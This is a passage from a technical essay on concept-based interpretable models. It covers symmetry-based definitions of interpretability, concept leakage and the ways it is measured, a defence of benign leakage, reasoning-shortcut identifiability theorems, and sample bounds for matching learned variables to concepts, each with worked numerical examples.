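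De Felice and colleagues point out that a Koopman model gets its simple dynamics by mapping the data to high-dimensional vectors that generally have no meaning. Physics-informed networks and symbolic regression start from inputs that someone has already chosen and named, so they assume variable alignment. In their workshop paper, Barbiero and colleagues apply the same reasoning to decision trees, which many people consider the standard example of an interpretable model. A reader can easily trace a tree that splits on the brightness of individual pixels but learns very little from it.

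The view is right when the model's inputs are already the quantities the user reasons with. Suppose an engineer wants to know how fast her machine will cool, and at each step the model moves the machine's temperature a fixed fraction of the way toward room temperature. Thermometers measure both temperatures and she understands the rule, so no hidden variable needs to be aligned with her concepts. De Felice and colleagues accept that physics-informed models can provide strong guarantees when the relevant laws are well specified.

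However, whether the inputs are meaningful enough depends on the question. The engineer understands a temperature reading, but she can't tell how worn a component is from a linear model that gives a separate weight to each of 500 readings. If thermal stress had a known formula, such as the total time above a threshold, she could calculate it from the readings, and a transparent model would again be enough. The case for separate concept variables is strongest when no such formula exists and a network has to learn the concept from examples.

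### Four symmetries

De Felice and colleagues define variable alignment and mechanism alignment separately, and claim only that both are necessary for interpretability. Barbiero and colleagues try to combine them in one testable definition. They build it from symmetries, meaning properties that stay the same under specified changes, and hypothesise that four symmetries are sufficient.

Inference equivariance requires two ways of reaching an answer to give the same result. The user can run the model and translate its output into her own terms, or she can translate the input and apply her own mental model. For the student with the two thermometers, the two results differ because none of the mental models available to her reproduces the exclusive-or.

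Information invariance requires the model's intermediate variables Z to keep everything in the input X that helps predict the output Y, so that I(Y; Z) = I(Y; X), where I measures shared information. Z should discard most of the rest. Nobody could compare the two routes on every possible image, but comparing them on combinations of a few concepts is much easier.

Concept-closure invariance requires translations between the model's labels and the user's to be sound. Structural invariance requires the model to have the same properties as the mental models the user can reason with, such as linearity or monotonicity. They correspond roughly to variable alignment and mechanism alignment, respectively.

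The extra conditions matter because inference equivariance alone excludes very little. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero and colleagues had defined interpretability by that condition and acknowledged that any function then qualifies in principle, given a suitable translation and user. The 2026 definition rules out the tree on pixels, because its variables aren't concepts. It also rules out concept-based models whose inference layer is an unconstrained neural network, however accurate they are. But it doesn't fully guarantee variable alignment, because a sound translation can still swap meanings, as in the Latin example.

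Barbiero and colleagues answer three objections in the workshop paper. One is that interpretability depends so much on the user and the task that no universal mathematical definition is possible. They reply that every symmetry except information invariance refers to a particular user, so the definition can be general even though the same model may be interpretable to one person and not to another. This is a good reply, but it means that somebody has to describe the user's mental models before applying the definition.

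Another objection is that four symmetries may not be enough, partly because researchers disagree about what properties such as simplicity mean. Barbiero and colleagues answer that they can add or refine symmetries. They therefore concede the point for now, and their proposal becomes hard to refute because they could respond to any counterexample by adding a fifth symmetry. The remaining objection is that the category theory will put many researchers off. Barbiero and colleagues reply that each symmetry also has an intuitive example.

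*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) is a later proposal that is more concrete about testing and reduces the four symmetries to three. First, a model's concept must change in the same direction as the user's, which rules out the reversed "overheating" variable. Second, the output must not change unless a concept does. Third, the mechanism must belong to a class that the user can reason about, which the paper describes by a transformation that leaves every function in the class unchanged.

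For example, they test for linearity by replacing the function's value at c with the average of its values at c + δ and c − δ. For f(c) = 3c, with c = 2 and δ = 1, the average of 9 and 3 is 6, which is also f(2). For f(c) = c², the average of 9 and 1 is 5, but f(2) is 4. The engineer's monotonicity constraint can be tested the same way. If she replaces each value with the largest value the function has reached so far, a non-decreasing function stays the same and any other function changes.

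The linearity test holds the rest of the input fixed, so a model can pass it even when the concept has no influence on the output. Barbiero and colleagues allow the slope and intercept to depend on features outside the concepts, so a model may use one line for red apples and another for green. A model could therefore set the slope to zero and compute the intercept from raw pixels with a neural network. Only the separate requirement that the output depend on the concepts alone excludes this, so an author who claims a linear mechanism should show that the model meets both requirements.

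Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, raise two objections to defining interpretability by symmetries. One is that the approach does not explain how a violated symmetry leads to a concrete failure. *The Standard Interpretable Model* partly answers this, because its tests measure the size of a violation, such as the gap of 1 in the quadratic example. But the tests don't establish how large a gap would lead the engineer to a bad decision.

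Joshi and colleagues also warn of a streetlight effect, in which researchers who look only for structure that respects human-friendly symmetries may overlook other structure that affects what the model does. This is a serious problem for anyone studying an existing network, but less so for a designer who gives the inference layer only named concepts. Other information then has no separate path to the output, though it can still get there through concept leakage.

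## Accurate concepts that carry extra information

Concept leakage can occur even in a model that predicts its concepts almost perfectly. Concept accuracy usually depends only on whether each score falls on the correct side of a threshold such as 0.5. But the inference layer receives the score itself, which can vary with something other than the concept without crossing the threshold.

### How a correct score can carry something else

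In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) studied leakage on several datasets, including dSprites, whose generated images each show a square, an ellipse or a heart. They used five yes-or-no concepts: one for shape (heart or not), one for size, one for rotation and two for position. The label has eight values. It depends on size and rotation if the shape is a square or an ellipse, and on which quarter of the image the shape is in if it is a heart.

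Parisini and colleagues then removed the two position concepts. An inference layer given only the true shape, size and rotation can do no better than chance at predicting which quarter each heart is in. If a third of the images show hearts, the best possible accuracy is 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 75%, and they measured 74.9%. Yet jointly trained models with a low weight on the concept loss predicted labels about as well as models with all five concepts. Their shape, size and rotation scores must therefore have contained information about position.

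One way to pass on a heart's position is to vary the heart score. Suppose the encoder gives a heart 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 or 0.80, depending on which quarter of the image it is in, and gives every other shape a score near 0. A threshold of 0.5 still separates hearts from other shapes in every image. But if the inference layer is a small neural network, it can learn that 0.85 means the lower left and so recover the position.

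Joint training favors this code. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, so guessing among four quarters gives a loss of ln 4 ≈ 1.39 per heart. The code removes that loss, but the less confident heart scores add an average of 0.14 to the concept loss. The total loss still falls unless the concept loss has a weight λ above about 10. Even then, the encoder can compress the four scores into the range from 0.96 to 0.99, which adds only 0.025 to the concept loss. More concept supervision reduces the differences between the scores but need not remove the code.

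The extra information may have nothing to do with any listed concept. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in which a model predicts gender from celebrity photographs. The model raises its score for "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team, visible in the picture, in the concept "young". Someone reading the explanation would think that age had influenced the prediction.

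Concept and label accuracy don't show whether a model's concepts carry extra information. Parisini and colleagues compared two dSprites models that both got about 99% of concepts and 96.5% of labels right. When they replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model did as well as an inference layer trained on true concepts, while the other fell 14 percentage points short. On another set of generated images, two models had 100% accuracy for both concepts and labels, but after the same replacement one had no shortfall and the other fell 67 points short.

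### Why the bottleneck does not limit information

A concept bottleneck model passes its input through a few named units, but it doesn't limit what each unit encodes. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that a unit could encode the entire input and still satisfy the concept loss, because that loss only requires the concept to be recoverable from the unit.

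They describe the missing requirement with two terms from statistics. A representation Zⱼ is sufficient for a concept Cⱼ if it keeps all the information about the concept. It is minimal if it keeps nothing else about the input X, that is, if

I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) = 0.

This means that once the concept is known, the unit's value gives no further information about the input. The heart score above is sufficient because it always separates hearts from other shapes, but it isn't minimal because, among hearts, it also reveals the quarter.

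Ordinary bottleneck models train only for sufficiency. Almudévar and colleagues propose minimal concept bottleneck models, which also penalise a unit for carrying information beyond its concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the unit's value towards 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The model also adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the encoder used 2.5 for hearts on the left and 3.5 for hearts on the right, each value would add a penalty of 0.5²/2 = 0.125, and the noise would hide most of the difference.

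Almudévar and colleagues report better interpretability and more reliable interventions than with existing alternatives. Their penalty is a term in the training loss, so it encourages minimality but does not guarantee it.

Exact minimality also conflicts with sufficiency when the input does not determine the concept. Suppose a patient with a bone spur and a patient without one have identical x-rays. A unit computed from the image has the same distribution of values for both. If the unit were minimal, its distribution would depend only on whether the patient has a spur, so it would be the same for all patients and the unit would carry no information about spurs. A designer can therefore require both properties in full only when the input determines the concept.

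### What makes models leak

Parisini and colleagues trained models under different conditions to find the main causes of leakage, one of which was low concept supervision. Leakage fell as they raised λ but levelled off above zero, and training could fail when λ exceeded about 10. On one simple dataset, only three of five runs reached 90% label accuracy at each of the highest λ settings.

The format of the scores also affects leakage. Unbounded scores leaked more than probabilities, even at their best setting, because they can carry more extra information. Rounding each score to yes or no removes most of that capacity but has its own drawbacks.

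Removing some of the concepts had a large effect, increasing leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, as expected from the dSprites case.

The remaining cause is an inference layer too simple for the task. When Parisini and colleagues kept the layer linear but made the true rule non-linear, leakage rose in seven of nine comparisons. The two thermometers show how this can happen. No linear rule can express their exclusive-or with values of 0 and 1, but suppose a network estimates the two concepts and gives these scores:

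| Thermometers showing overheating | Scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.20 |
| One | 0.95 and 0.45 | 1.40 |
| Both | 0.55 and 0.55 | 1.10 |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, and the linear rule "fault if the sum exceeds 1.25" is always right. The student can now follow the mechanism, but the encoder has already computed the exclusive-or and hidden the result in the scores. Constraining the mechanism can therefore damage the alignment of the variables.

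### Measuring leakage

All the main measures compare what the predicted concepts reveal with what the true concepts reveal, so they need labelled concepts on test data.

Debole and colleagues start with the concepts least correlated with the label, which should be nearly useless for predicting it. They train one simple classifier on the true values of the first ℓ concepts and another on the model's predictions of them. Each classifier receives an F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1 that takes both missed cases and false alarms into account. They repeat this for every ℓ from 1 to the number of concepts k, and average the gaps in favour of the predicted concepts:

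LEAK = (1 / kZ) Σ max(F1_predicted(ℓ) − F1_true(ℓ), 0).

Here Z is 1 minus the average F1 of the true concepts, which makes the largest possible value 1.

They applied the measure to five kinds of model on three image datasets. On generated images of coloured objects, a standard bottleneck model scored 0.99 out of 1 for both its concepts and its labels, but had a LEAK of 0.18. On the celebrity photographs, its LEAK was 0.41, with "big lips" and "bald" contributing the most. A model trained on concept labels from a vision-language model predicted gender equally well but had a LEAK of 0.99.

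A low LEAK value is harder to interpret, because inaccurate concepts can also produce one. On bird photographs, the two models with the least accurate concepts had the lowest LEAK, 0.01, and the model with the most accurate concepts had the highest, 0.10. Poor predictions carry less information than the true concepts, so the gap is negative and the formula counts it as zero. The classifiers are also linear, so they can miss information that is encoded nonlinearly.

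Parisini and colleagues measure information directly. Their concepts-task score for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)),

where ĉᵢ is the predicted concept, cᵢ the true one, y the label and H(y) the label's entropy, the average number of bits needed to state it. The interconcept score does the same for pairs of concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

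In the heart example, the label has an entropy of 2.92 bits, with 0.92 for whether the shape is a heart and 2 for which of the four remaining possibilities applies. The true shape concept supplies only the 0.92 bits. When the image shows a heart, the leaky score also supplies the 2 bits about the quarter. A third of images show hearts, so this adds 0.67 bits on average, and CTL = 0.67 / 2.92 = 0.23. If the model also had an accurate concept for left or right, its interconcept score with the heart score would be 0.26, though the true concepts are unrelated.

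To validate the scores, Parisini and colleagues first checked that they stayed near zero for models trained separately on yes-or-no concepts, which should not leak. They then trained models with varying amounts of leakage in eight dataset settings and compared the scores with the loss of accuracy after all concepts were corrected. CTL's correlation with this loss was statistically significant in every setting, ranging from 0.49 on images of skin lesions to 0.84. ICL's correlation was usually weaker. The correlation for an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, ranged from −0.06 to 0.82, and that measure gave substantial values even for the models that should not leak. Parisini and colleagues acknowledge that the loss of accuracy is an imperfect measure of leakage, because a model that gets worse when someone corrects its concepts must be leaking, but one that improves may also be leaking.

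*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, by Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), asks how much the predicted concepts add to all the true concepts together:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

They estimate the leakage by training one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from both the true and predicted concepts, then taking the difference between their average losses. In the dSprites example without position concepts, the leakage is 0.67 bits, because the true concepts leave that much of the label unknown and the leaky score supplies it. With the position concepts included, the true concepts determine the label, so the measure is zero even if the heart score still encodes position. Reporting only this measure could therefore miss leakage between concepts, which CTL and ICL would detect.

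Makonnen and colleagues tested their measure almost entirely on artificial data in which they controlled the amount of leakage. The estimates moved in the right direction in nearly all settings but depended on the classifier. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the most reliable. Random forests often gave negative values, which are impossible for this quantity. In a preliminary test on trained bottleneck models, leakage fell as λ rose, as expected.

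### Aligned variables cannot leak

Marconato and colleagues show that leakage is a failure of disentanglement, and therefore of alignment. Under their definition, an aligned variable M depends only on its concept G and independent noise. When G is fixed, only the noise can change M, and the noise contains no information about the label or other concepts. M therefore contains no more information about the label than G does, so its CTL is zero.

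An aligned variable can still help predict other concepts. If bald people in the data often have beards, a perfect "bald" variable helps predict beards, but only as much as real baldness does. CTL and ICL therefore subtract the information that the true concepts already provide.

The result assumes that the noise terms are independent of one another and of the other variables, and that no hidden factor influences several of them. Images often violate these assumptions. Suppose an x-ray model gives a bone spur a probability of 0.6 because the image is blurred, and blurred images tend to come from portable machines used on sicker patients. The probability may be exactly right, but its closeness to 0.5 carries information about the patient's health that the inference layer can use.

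The result also depends on how finely the labels describe the concept. If a variable represents thermal stress accurately but the test labels are only "high" or "low", the measures may indicate leakage only because the variable is more precise than the labels.

### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that eliminating leakage, which most researchers in the field treat as a defect, would make these models impractical. Nobody can list in advance every concept a future task will need. Even models with automatically generated concepts are usually less accurate than opaque networks, which suggests that their concept sets are also incomplete. If the input contains information about the label that the concepts lack (I(Y; X | C) > 0), a model can use that information only by leaking it. Since users generally care a great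 deal about accuracy, Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that designers should control leakage instead of trying to remove it.

The proposal is a controlled form called benign leakage. Each concept's representation splits into a component C̄ᵢ, which changes when someone corrects the concept, and a residual Rᵢ, which doesn't. Two conditions must hold, at least approximately:

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residuals hold all the information about the label that the concepts lack.
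- Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). The component C̄ᵢ adds as much information about the label as the true concept does, given the other concepts.

"Sufficiency" here concerns the label, whereas Almudévar and colleagues use the word for information about a concept.

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that measures the model's label error when all its concepts have their true values. Minimising this term provably achieves sufficiency if corrections are already localised and the inference layer is flexible enough. There is no such proof for localisation, but the paper suggests that it arises because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the corrected units is simpler than storing the same concept again elsewhere.

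The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. A hybrid model had 22 units named for these concepts and a side channel of 500 unnamed units. Trained with the additional term, it identified 73% of the birds, compared with 48% for a bottleneck model with very little leakage. Its concepts were almost as accurate as the bottleneck model's (93.7% against 93.9% on a ranking measure), and correcting them improved its predictions. Correcting the concepts of a large hybrid model trained without the term did not improve its predictions.

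Espinosa Zarlenga also compared how the two models used the concepts. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights were the same in both models. Two low-leakage models trained from different random starting points shared 4.5, while a hybrid trained without the additional term shared only 2.0 with the low-leakage model. In another test, an otherwise opaque network trained with the term but no concept loss responded to corrections, and the units assigned to concepts predicted them with a score of 81%, where chance is 50%. Results on four further tasks were similar for models whose residuals remain after a correction. Accuracy could still fall in models where a correction overwrites the leaked information. On animal photographs with 9 of 85 concepts, ordinary jointly trained bottlenecks started out more accurate than the low-leakage model but got worse as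 people corrected them.

These experiments refute the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless. They are less convincing as evidence that the leaky model reaches its predictions in the same way. Five large weights can match even when 500 small ones together determine many predictions, and something outside the 22 concepts must account for much of the 25-point gain in accuracy.

### Can claims against leakage be tested?

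Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that most claims that leakage harms interpretability are unfalsifiable because they lack a measurable definition of interpretability. The leaky hybrid matches or beats the low-leakage model on the usual measures, such as concept accuracy and response to corrections. The criticism is fair against anyone who calls leaky models "uninterpretable" without defining the term.

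It does not apply to a claim of variable alignment. Under the name-transfer definition, a heart score must not change when only the heart moves. Anyone who can generate such images can test this, and the leaky score fails the test. Finding two images with the same concept values but different outputs would likewise refute the claim that a user can work out a model's output from its concepts.

In reply to the second point, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions if its concept set is incomplete. This confuses the model's prediction with the correct answer. If a model's output depends only on 22 correctly named concepts, those concepts explain the output completely, even when it is wrong, though they don't explain the bird's actual species.

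Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts that describe a local biopsy, such as tumour grade, when the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the grade score also encodes the spread, a doctor who corrects the grade changes the model's information about the spread too. Benign leakage would prevent this by keeping that information in a residual that the correction doesn't change, but the doctor still couldn't see that the recommendation depended on the spread. Parisini and colleagues conclude that such a task is unsuitable for a concept-based model if no further concepts are available. That conclusion is safer for a doctor who has to check the reasons for a treatment, but the leaky model is better for a birdwatcher who mainly wants the right species and occasionally corrects a wing colour.

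Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may raise safety problems but sets them aside as general problems of neural networks. Leaked information may be an accidental pattern in the training data, and corrections may stop working when conditions change. These problems still matter to someone who chose a concept-based model in order to notice them, even if other networks share them.

### What remains of the guarantee

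An author who accepts benign leakage can still guarantee that a named component C̄ᵢ matches its concept, but this needs separate grounds, because localisation compares only amounts of information about the label. A component could supply the right amount while encoding the wrong fact. The author also has to give up the claim that the output depends only on the named concepts, and should report the model's accuracy without its residuals.

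If the extra information is mixed into the score itself, as with the hearts, there is no separate component to make a claim about. At most, the author can claim that a score above 0.5 means a heart. That claim is useful to a person who reads the rounded value, but it doesn't cover the other information that the inference layer takes from the score.

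## When training data are enough to recover the intended concepts and rules

Joint reasoning shortcuts arise when a model has more than one way to fit the training labels, but some tasks allow only one. Suppose a model reads two handwritten digits separately, using the same network for each, and learns to output their sum. Two 1s add up to 2 and two 3s add up to 6, so a model that read 1 and 3 as the same digit would get one of these sums wrong. The same holds for any other two digits, so the model must give each digit its own code. If the training data contain every pair of digits, the labels then determine the rule's output for every pair of codes.

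The theorem by Bortolotti and colleagues extends this reasoning to any task that meets four conditions. A model that fits the data perfectly is then guaranteed to have learned the intended concepts and rule, up to reordering and relabelling, so someone still has to use labelled examples to attach the right names.

### The four conditions

Invertibility means that the input determines the true concepts. It fails, for example, when one bone hides another in an x-ray. A developer can look for failures by asking two radiologists to label the same images independently. Frequent disagreement suggests that the images don't determine the concept, or that the radiologists define it differently. Agreement on a sample supports invertibility but can't prove it for every image.

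The theorem also requires deterministic labels, so the true concepts must determine the output. If overheating is the only concept and a machine fails half the time when it overheats, this condition doesn't hold. The usual cause is a missing concept. If the data include concept labels, a developer can search for two examples with the same concepts but different outputs. One such pair disproves the condition unless an example was mislabelled. When there are many concepts, few examples share every value, so finding no such pair is only weak evidence that the condition holds.

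Extremality limits the inference layer's confidence when the encoder is uncertain about a concept. If the layer predicts failure when overheating is certain and no failure when overheating is certainly absent, it must not become more confident when the encoder divides its probability between the two. Bortolotti and colleagues state the condition so that it allows equal confidence, but their proof requires confidence to be strictly lower. The difference matters for a layer that rounds each concept to yes or no, because such a layer is as confident when a concept's probability is 0.6 as when it is 1. A model with this layer could fit every label perfectly while giving the right concept a probability of only 0.6.

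A developer can often check extremality from the design. It holds for layers that take the output for every possible concept combination and average these outputs, weighted by the encoder's probabilities. With two possible outputs, it also holds for any linear layer that favours one output for each combination. With more outputs, the developer has to check the margins between the layer's weights. Extremality isn't guaranteed for a general neural network, which could learn to map a heart score of 0.85 to "lower left".

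The remaining condition is that the task has no deterministic shortcuts. A deterministic model amounts to two lookup tables, one from true concepts to predicted concepts and one from predicted concepts to outputs. The model is a shortcut if it gets every training label right but differs from the intended model by more than reordering and relabelling. The number of possible tables is finite, so in principle a developer can count the shortcuts.

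One example is the task of predicting whether the sum of two digits is odd or even, using only the digits 0, 1 and 2, with every pair in the training data. There are 27 ways to assign one of three codes to each digit. To fit the labels, 1 must have a different code from both 0 and 2, which leaves 12 ways. Six of these give each digit its own code and are harmless. The other six give 0 and 2 the same code. An encoder that merges them uses only four of the nine entries in the output table. The five unused entries can each be odd or even, so each merged encoder fits the labels with 2⁵ = 32 different tables. That makes 6 × 32 = 192 shortcuts, or 384 if the model may also swap the two digits, which agrees with Bortolotti and colleagues' estimate.

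To do this count, the developer has to know the true rule and which concept combinations occur in training. Both are easier to determine for arithmetic tasks than for tasks involving arthritis, where this is hard. The number of tables also grows doubly exponentially with the number of concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* describes two tools for tasks in which the developer supplies the rule. A program called countrss estimates how many shortcuts a task has, and a procedure by Takemura and colleagues (2026) checks whether the constraints allow only the intended encoding.

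For a model with two or more concepts, the number of shortcuts is never zero if the encoder and the rule are both unrestricted and there are no concept labels. Suppose the output distinguishes all four combinations of two yes-or-no concepts, the most informative output possible. An encoder can still assign the four combinations to four codes in 4! = 24 ways, and a learned rule can undo any of them. Only eight of these assignments amount to reordering the concepts or flipping their values, so the other 16 are shortcuts. A developer who wants to use the theorem must therefore restrict the encoder, restrict the rule or add concept labels. In the addition task, the guarantee is possible because the encoder reads each digit separately.

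### Why lookup tables are enough

A real encoder may label the same digit differently depending on the handwriting, or split its probability between two digits. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that this flexibility creates no new shortcuts if the task has no deterministic ones.

Because the true concepts determine the output, a perfect fit gives every training label a probability of 1. An encoder might mix the intended reading with another one. Because there are no deterministic shortcuts, the other reading, used with the same rule, must give the wrong output for at least one combination of true concepts. If the encoder uses only the other reading for some inputs with this combination, the model gets those inputs wrong. If it assigns a probability of 90% to the intended concepts and 10% to the others, extremality keeps the probability of the right output below 1. For a layer that averages,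 that probability is 0.9, which adds −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11 to the loss. Neither case fits perfectly, so a model with a perfect fit must be deterministic, and every deterministic model that fits is an intended one.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* gives a stronger result for models whose rule the developer supplies. If no shortcut exists under that rule, a model that fits the training data perfectly recovers the true concepts without any relabelling. This requires a rule that treats the concept values differently. Exclusive-or gives the same answer when both inputs flip, so a model can swap 0 and 1 throughout and still answer correctly. Using the sum of the two bits as the rule prevents this, because the swap would change a sum of 0 to 2.

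### Removing the shortcuts

Concept labels constrain the encoder directly. If they cover every concept in every combination, an encoder that fits them must identify the concepts correctly. With partial coverage, a flexible encoder can fit the labelled combinations and mislabel the rest. Full coverage is rarely possible, since ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations and the 112 bird attributes have about 5 × 10³³. Even with complete labels, the model can learn the wrong rule if two concepts nearly always occur together in training, because the rule can use either one.

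A developer can supervise the rule by training the inference layer on true concepts paired with outputs. This needs no further annotation once concept labels exist. However, a correct rule still gives misleading explanations if the encoder supplies it with the wrong concepts.

Training on several tasks that share concepts can help, depending on the tasks. Suppose a model with a fixed rule for addition is trained only on 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read the digits as 3 + 6 and 4 + 1. Also training it to say whether the first digit is larger doesn't exclude this reading. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* recommends training it on the product instead, but is wrong to claim that only the intended reading then fits these two pairs, because a model that swaps 4 with 5 and 3 with 2 still gets both sums and both products right. Adding two more sums to the training data solves the problem.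 The model must read 5 correctly to get 5 + 5 = 10, and then 3 correctly to get 5 + 3 = 8. The original sums then determine 4 and 2.

Processing each object separately stops an encoder from mixing information about different objects. Bortolotti and colleagues do this in all their experiments. It suits digits in separate images, or objects that a detector can crop from a scene. It helps much less with thermal stress and degradation, which both come from the same temperature history.

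Reconstruction adds a network that rebuilds the input from the predicted concepts and extra variables for style, such as handwriting. If the encoder merges 3 and 5, the image is hard to rebuild, unless the style variables reveal the digit. But reconstruction still allows any one-to-one recoding, including the 16 bad ones above. Contrastive training teaches the encoder to give similar outputs for altered copies of an image, such as cropped or blurred ones, and different outputs for different images. This also discourages merging, but it doesn't determine what each code means.

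When Bortolotti and colleagues tried these methods on the odd-or-even task, concept labels improved every measure. Adding reconstruction, contrastive training or a term that spreads predictions across the concept values did not further improve the concepts or the rule, although contrastive training did reduce merging. According to the overview in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, concept labels have prevented all shortcuts on arithmetic and logic benchmarks but not on a driving dataset. Many of the other methods have no results on most of these benchmarks.

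### Supervising concepts and rules together

Bortolotti and colleagues trained a bottleneck model on a version of the odd-or-even task that leaves out every pair with an even digit before an odd one. They used neither kind of supervision, one kind or both, and the results show why both matter. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, averaged over five runs. For the rule scores, the researchers gave the inference layer the true digits.

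| Supervision | Labels, familiar pairs | Rule, familiar pairs | Labels, omitted pairs | Rule, omitted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| Rule only | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Concepts only | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

All four models score equally well on familiar pairs. With full concept labels alone, the label score falls from 0.97 to 0.40 on the omitted pairs, because a model can identify the digits correctly without having learned how to label combinations it has never seen. Rule supervision alone barely changes the label scores.

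With both kinds of supervision, the label score is 0.97 on familiar and omitted pairs alike. But the rule score on the omitted pairs is still only 0.69 and varies widely between runs (±0.27), so Bortolotti and colleagues conclude that the model has not learned the intended rule. The label score on the omitted pairs is also a weak test, because an even digit plus an odd one always makes an odd sum, and a model could do well on these pairs by always answering "odd".

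### From a perfect fit to a trained network

The theorem describes models that reach the lowest possible loss on the whole data distribution, but developers train on finite datasets and stop before reaching that minimum. A model can have high accuracy even when its loss is still far above the minimum.

The addition task has no shortcuts when the model reads the digits separately, so it is a fair test of this gap. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a bottleneck model on it without concept labels, adding a small entropy term to the loss to help training. The model got F1 scores of 0.98 for the sums, 0.99 for the digits and 1.00 for the rule. Without the entropy term, it still scored 0.98 for the sums, but only 0.74 for the digits and 0.37 for the rule. Its test loss was 0.26, up from 0.11 with the term. The theorem doesn't cover a model with a loss that high, even if its sums are accurate.

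Even a loss very close to zero may not be enough. A linear layer followed by the usual conversion to probabilities never gives an output a probability of exactly 1, so it never reaches the perfect fit that the theorem requires. With large weights, it can come close while the concepts are still wrong. Suppose an encoder gives overheating a probability of 0.6 on hot machines and 0.4 on cool ones, and the layer computes σ(100 × (score − 0.5)). The model then gives the right output a probability of 0.99995 in both cases. Large weights can also bring the loss close to zero for the two-thermometer scores that hide an exclusive-or. Papers that rely on the theorem should therefore report the loss and the concept probabilities as well as accuracy.

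Some results do apply to finite datasets, but they need stricter assumptions. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* presents one by Wang and colleagues (2023) for a model that reads k objects with the same network and combines them by a fixed, known rule. The rule must give different outputs for k copies of one value and k copies of another. Addition qualifies because 1 + 1 and 3 + 3 differ, but odd-or-even doesn't because both sums are even. Under these conditions, as the label error approaches zero, the concept error is at most a constant times

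(label error)^(1/k).

Ignoring the constant, a label error of 1% allows a concept error of 10% for two digits and about 32% for four. The number of training examples needed grows roughly as 1/εᵏ, where ε is the acceptable concept error and k is the number of digits, so halving ε for two digits takes about four times as much data. The result doesn't apply to a dataset containing only 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, because neither pair repeats a digit and shortcuts remain.

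He and Li (2025; also summarised in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*) treat the problem as a set of constraints on how the model may read its inputs. They show that a task is learnable only if these constraints have a single solution. If there are several, the concept error that remains with unlimited data depends on how much the solutions disagree. A developer whose task has a few shortcuts may still have useful assurance if those shortcuts agree with the intended reading on most concepts.

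### Recovering the variables before naming them

Another approach first recovers the underlying factors from the inputs, then uses concept labels mainly to identify each factor. GlanceNets (Marconato et al., 2022), an early example, learn disentangled variables and align them with concept labels to prevent leakage. However, they assume that the concepts are independent in the dataset, and concepts such as baldness and beards often are not.

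In *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025) calculate how many labels are enough when concepts may depend on one another. They start with an encoder from causal representation learning, a family of methods that try to recover the causes behind the data. Even in theory, these methods usually leave the order of the causes undetermined and recover each cause only up to a transformation. A small labelled dataset then determines which variable matches which concept and how to convert its values.

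Their guarantee assumes that the encoder has already separated the causes perfectly and that each concept corresponds to one cause or one group of causes. In the linear version, each concept must also be a linear function of p known features of its variable, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. For d variables, the number of labelled examples n is sufficient if

n ≥ 64c²σ²(p + √(8p log(d/δ)) + 8 log(d/δ)) / E².

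Here δ is the accepted probability of failure and E is the accepted error in the coefficients. The constant c grows as the correlations between variables approach the largest value the theorem allows. When p = 1, that value is 1/14, or about 0.07, so this guarantee still requires nearly uncorrelated variables, even though Fokkema and colleagues drop the independence assumption.

Suppose there are ten variables, each concept is a rescaled variable with a coefficient of 1, the noise σ is 0.1 and no correlation exceeds 1/28. Matching every concept with 95% probability requires E = 0.5, and the formula gives about 2,500 labelled examples. With 1,000 variables it gives about 4,500, because d appears only inside a logarithm. Fokkema and colleagues also offer a version that doesn't require the form of the transformation to be known. They prove that it finds the right matches as the number of labels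 grows without limit, but they don't show how many labels are enough.

In their experiments, much smaller labelled sets were often enough to match variables to concepts. On images of three-dimensional objects, with one of the two encoders tested, the linear method matched about 97% of the variables correctly from 100 labelled examples and all of them from 1,000. But the matched variables explained only 43% of the variation in the concepts with 1,000 examples and 44% with 10,000. Replacing the linear method with a neural network raised this to 65%. On a simulated time series, one encoder's variables explained only 28%, even though every match was correct. Labels can identify the variable closest to a concept, but matching doesn't correct an encoder that has failed to separate the causes. This guarantee also covers only the variables, so a developer needs a separate argument for the rule.

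### Who supplies the labels

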